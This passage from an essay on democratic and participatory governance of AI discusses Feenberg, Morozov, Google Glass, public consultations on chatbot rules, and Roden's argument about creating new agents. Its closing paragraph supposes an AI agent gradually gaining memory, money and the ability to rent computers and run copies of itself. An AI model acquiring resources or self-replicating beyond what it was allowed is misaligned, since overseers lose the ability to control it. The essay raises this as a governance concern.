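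Gerald Doppelt, the philosopher who discusses the AIDS trials, accepts that people can change designs but doubts that every such change is democratic. One of Feenberg's cases is the Minitel, a terminal that the French telephone company designed for looking up information. Its users turned it into a way to chat with strangers, often about sex. Doppelt objects that a company that profits from its customers' unexpected tastes is following the market. He also asks whose interests should count when they conflict. Residents who block a data centre may protect their water and electricity bills while delaying a service that people elsewhere want, and Feenberg gives no rule for deciding between the two groups.

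Doppelt's other objection is that experts often have authority because they work for the owners. Showing that another design would work as well does not give outsiders a right to demand it. Feenberg, in *Critical Constructivism*, calls managers' freedom to choose without consulting those affected *operational autonomy*. The term describes the owners' power well but does not answer the moral question. Doppelt's better approach is to ask when a technology violates rights that matter more than property. Child labour became illegal partly because people came to see it as such a violation. An employer's secret use of AI to rank its workers could be a similar case, though a chatbot's tone of voice probably couldn't.

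### The purposes that nobody voted on

The writer Evgeny Morozov thinks most proposals to democratise AI begin too late. In *The AI We Deserve*, an essay in Boston Review (2024), he divides critics into "realists", who accept AI roughly as it is and want more oversight, and "refuseniks", who think its military origins have ruined it. He asks instead what computer scientists might have built without the Cold War. Corporations, government offices and armed forces wanted machines that reached fixed goals efficiently, and no organised group spoke for anyone else. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", later said the field would have grown much more slowly if its founders had needed to persuade scientists in other disciplines to fund it.

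As an alternative, Morozov revives an idea from Hans Otto Storm, an American radio engineer and novelist. Storm imagined a Stone Age man who strolls about with nothing in mind, notices a stone that would make a good spearhead, and gets the idea of the spear from it. Morozov thinks computers could help people discover purposes in this way, and he describes using ChatGPT one afternoon to build a language-learning app. But the app depends on paid services, one of which costs $99 a month, and he notes that a company that charges for each query has no reason to help its users share the answers.

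His political examples come from Latin America. In the early 1970s, Salvador Allende's government in Chile began Project Cybersyn, a computer system meant to help workers manage the industries they had taken over. A military coup ended the project in 1973, before anyone could learn whether workers would really run it. In Argentina, the scientist Oscar Varsavsky proposed using computers to show citizens several possible styles of national development, with the costs of each, so that they could choose. This is close to what Guston calls foresight. These cases show that people imagined other uses for computers, but they show little about how well those uses would have worked.

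Morozov concludes that "'Democratic AI' requires actual democracy". A legislator drafting a bill would find this advice hard to follow, but it suggests judging any public consultation about AI by whether people may discuss what the technology is for.

### Google Glass and the meaning of privacy

There is sometimes a useful period for consultation after people have seen a technology but before everybody depends on it. Olya Kudina and Peter-Paul Verbeek studied such a period in *Ethics from Within* (2019). In 2013 Google began selling Glass, a pair of glasses with a camera and a tiny screen, to selected testers for $1,500. Few people had worn it, but many had seen videos of it and had opinions.

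Kudina and Verbeek think a technology can change the values by which people judge it, which further complicates the Collingridge dilemma. Mišić (2021), in *Ethics and governance in the digital age*, explains that people may keep using a word such as "privacy" while its meaning shifts. Forecasters will therefore tend to judge a device by today's values, which its future users may not share. If they wait to learn what those users think, the device may be entrenched by then.

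Kudina and Verbeek instead read online discussions of Glass to see how encountering it was changing people's idea of privacy. A person who had thought of privacy as keeping strangers out of their home or email now had to decide whether they could object to a stranger's glasses on a bus. They offer this kind of study as a modest form of anticipation. The change in values is already visible in what people write, so nobody has to guess, and the company can still alter the product.

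In June 2013 Google said it would not approve face-recognition apps for Glass, and in January 2015 it stopped selling the device to consumers. Glass failed partly because of worries about privacy, and also because of its price and odd appearance. Those worries did not keep camera glasses off the market permanently, and Meta has sold millions of them in the 2020s.

People who comment online are not a fair sample of the public, and their first reactions may differ from their habits ten years later. Studying how values change also can't show whether the change is an improvement. If people stop minding that strangers film them, they may have learned that it does little harm, or they may have given up. Winner's idea of reverse adaptation, in which people adjust their ends to suit their means, would describe the second case. Still, a regulator could learn a lot by studying how the first users of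 AI companions talk about friendship. It would have to do so quickly, because for AI the middle period may last only months.

### Four attempts to ask

AI companies and governments have begun to consult people about AI and related technology. The results depended heavily on who set the questions.

| Organiser | People who took part | Who chose the questions | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | The organisers, though participants could add rules | A research model, and later one principle for Claude |
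| Taiwan's government, 2024 | 447 citizens | Officials | A law against online fraud |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | OpenAI | Parts of its rules for model behaviour |
| The United Nations, 2025–26 | Governments, with experts and interested groups | The General Assembly | A new forum and a scientific panel, but no rules for AI |

Anthropic trains its models partly on a *constitution*, a list of written principles that a model uses to criticise and improve its own answers. *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI*, from the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that experiments with public decision-making, calls the technique a promising place to start because the public can understand and influence written principles more easily than ordinary training methods. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*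 (2023) describes a sample that roughly matched American adults by age, gender, income and region. The organisers invited participants to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" by voting on existing rules or writing new ones.

The voting took place on Polis, a website that groups people by how they vote and looks for statements that every group supports. It scores consensus by multiplying together the share of each group that agrees. With two groups of equal size, a rule that 95% of one group and 35% of the other support scores 0.95 × 0.35, or about 0.33. A rule that 60% of each group support scores 0.36 and ranks higher, although fewer people support it overall. This stops a large group from imposing its wishes on a small one, but it also excludes the most divisive questions, which are the ones people most need a fair way to decide.

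Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) found in *Collective Constitutional AI* that a model trained on a constitution drawn from public input showed less bias on nine social dimensions than one trained on Anthropic's own constitution, and did equally well at ordinary tasks. The exercise led to a small but real change in March 2024, when Anthropic added one of the public's principles, on respect for people with disabilities, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. Anthropic's own staff wrote most of the much longer constitution that the company published in January 2026.

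OpenAI's exercise was more international. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that participants each saw 5 to 20 prompts that OpenAI had selected in advance, ranked four possible answers to each prompt, and explained their choices. To compare these rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, OpenAI had an AI model rank the same answers by applying the Spec. It didn't ask anyone to read the Spec. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Disagreements were usually about politics, sexual or graphic content, or criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

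The 80% figure may overstate how well the Spec matches people's preferences. If OpenAI counted agreement on pairs of answers, random choices would have agreed about 50% of the time. The ranking model had also learned from earlier data about human preferences, as OpenAI acknowledges, so it may sometimes have predicted what people like instead of applying the Spec.

Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the guidelines on political content changed as a result. OpenAI had a sensible reason for not simply following the participants' views. People who judge one conversation at a time are not considering what happens when a permissive rule applies to hundreds of millions of users, some of whom may want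 to manipulate voters. But OpenAI could have told participants about that danger and asked them again. It also did not check the final proposals with them, which it lists as a limitation of the study.

Neither company asked the public whether to train a more capable model, how fast to proceed or who should profit. By Morozov's test, people could discuss how the chatbot behaves but not what it is for.

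Taiwan's consultation had the clearest effect. Scammers were using fake videos of celebrities to advertise bogus investments. In March 2024 the government texted 200,000 random phone numbers and chose a representative group from those who volunteered. The participants discussed the problem online in small groups. That July, Taiwan's parliament passed a law that makes online platforms verify who their advertisers are and share liability for some losses. The government would probably have acted on fraud anyway, because voters overwhelmingly oppose it. The discussion helped mainly by showing that people would accept strict duties for platforms.

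### Cover, delay and unequal power

Critics suspect that companies consult the public to look accountable. Mišić describes a similar charge of "ethics washing", in which a company promotes research on ethics to ward off criticism and regulation without committing to behave ethically. Jasanoff thinks governments often use ethics committees this way, bringing them in at the end to reassure everyone. In 1969 the American planner Sherry Arnstein ranked forms of participation on an eight-rung ladder, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. Both company exercises belong near the middle, on the rung she called consultation, where people can speak but nobody has to act on what they say.

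The charge is hard to prove because it concerns motives. OpenAI published its data and admitted that it had rejected some proposals, which a company interested only in appearances might have avoided. A promise made beforehand is a better safeguard than trust. A company could let an outside body choose the questions, and commit to adopting the results or publishing its reasons for refusing. Governments can go further by following a citizens' assembly with a binding vote, which gave Ireland's assembly its influence. Ireland's parliament asked 99 randomly chosen citizens and a chair to consider the country's ban on abortion, and in May 2018 the electorate voted by about two to one to remove the ban.

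People also participate without being invited. Chilvers and Kearnes (2019) criticise research that relies on fixed ideas of what participation is, and they count activism as one of its forms. The campaign against sterile seeds, the screenwriters' strike of 2023 and the local opposition that has stopped American data centres all influenced decisions that the people involved had not been invited to help make. Companies can hardly use such protests to legitimise their decisions, but the protests favour people who are already organised.

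Slowness is a more serious objection for AI than for most technologies. Ireland took about a year and a half from the assembly's first sessions to the vote, and an ability that doubles every six months would grow eightfold in that time. But a standing panel of citizens could decide in advance which risks are unacceptable and what evidence should halt a training run, and engineers could then stop the run in seconds. Participation can also speed things up. The AIDS activists wanted new drugs to reach patients sooner, and officials loosened their rules partly in response.

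Unequal power is harder to fix. Organisers can pay participants, provide childcare and choose people at random, so that lobbyists and retired people don't dominate a meeting. They can also hire independent experts to answer questions. But these measures don't give participants access to a company's unreleased models or accounts, and participants can't discuss a danger that only the company knows about. Governments would first have to require disclosure, through the same reporting rules that adaptive governance needs.

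### People who cannot attend

The 1,000 Americans who chose rules for Anthropic's chatbot were also choosing, in a small way, for users in other countries. OpenAI recruited more widely but required participants to read English, which excluded most of the world's population.

The United Nations has tried to include every country in discussions about governing AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with the first dialogue set for Geneva in July 2026. Countries with no AI industry can take part, and so can companies, researchers and campaigners. The panel summarises evidence but may not tell governments what to do, and the dialogue produces only a summary by its chairs. Neither covers military AI. The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.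 The new bodies let many people affected by AI express their views, but they have no authority over the companies that make it.

Future people cannot take part in today's decisions, but others can speak for them. In 2015 the Japanese town of Yahaba held discussions about its future in which some residents played the part of people living there in 2060. Those residents gave more weight to long-term investment than those who spoke as themselves. Role-play like this can correct for short-sightedness, but the players still have to guess what people in 2060 will want. It works best for needs that hardly change, such as clean water or the ability to reverse mistakes.

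### Who may decide about new kinds of agents

Roden raises a problem that no recruiting method can solve. It concerns disconnection, the point at which something humans made begins to act outside the human system. Roden (2018), in *Disconnection at the Limit*, argues that no ordinary political process could settle whether to bring this about. His reasoning can be set out in four steps:

1. A fair decision has to include everyone with a right to take part in it.
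2. A disconnection could produce agents very different from any that exist, and could change the people who become part of it.
3. Whether such beings have a right to take part is one of the things in dispute.
4. Anyone who draws up the list of participants beforehand has already answered that question.

Therefore no existing public can settle the matter in advance.

Roden writes that "the voices that will contribute to the decision cannot be fixed independently" of a dispute about who has the right to decide. He adds that the change might alter the standards people use to judge it.

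Part of this problem also arises in ordinary democracy, because no group can vote on who belongs to it until someone has decided who may vote. An electorate can still change its own membership and correct an earlier mistake. Swiss men voted against giving women the vote in national elections in 1959, then voted in favour in 1971. But Swiss women could argue their case during those twelve years, which an agent that nobody has made yet can't do.

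That difference supports the case for waiting. A later public can reverse a decision not to create a new kind of agent, but perhaps not a decision to create one. Roden could answer that waiting favours those who already exist. It does, but most people think a being who never exists has not been wronged, whereas present people could lose a great deal. An existing public can't speak for posthumans, but it can legitimately refuse to take an irreversible step for now. Roden's argument counts much more strongly against a final decision to go ahead than against waiting.

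Most AI policy doesn't raise the problem. When a city decides whether employers may use software to screen job applicants, the applicants, employers and voters are the same kinds of people before and after. Their values may change, as Kudina and Verbeek found with privacy, but they can still object and vote again. The trouble that machines already cause for public consultations is also ordinary. In 2017 an American regulator received about 22 million comments on its internet rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Officials can deal with this by checking who is a person, which is not yet a philosophically difficult task.

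Participatory governance would become difficult if AI systems had interests of their own, or if people came to think so. A company might reach that point without anyone deciding to. It could give an agent a longer memory, then its own money, then permission to rent computers and run copies of itself, and each step might look like an ordinary product decision. A legislature that wants the public to have a say would need to choose one of those steps beforehand, such as letting an agent rent its own computers, and require companies to ask before they take it.
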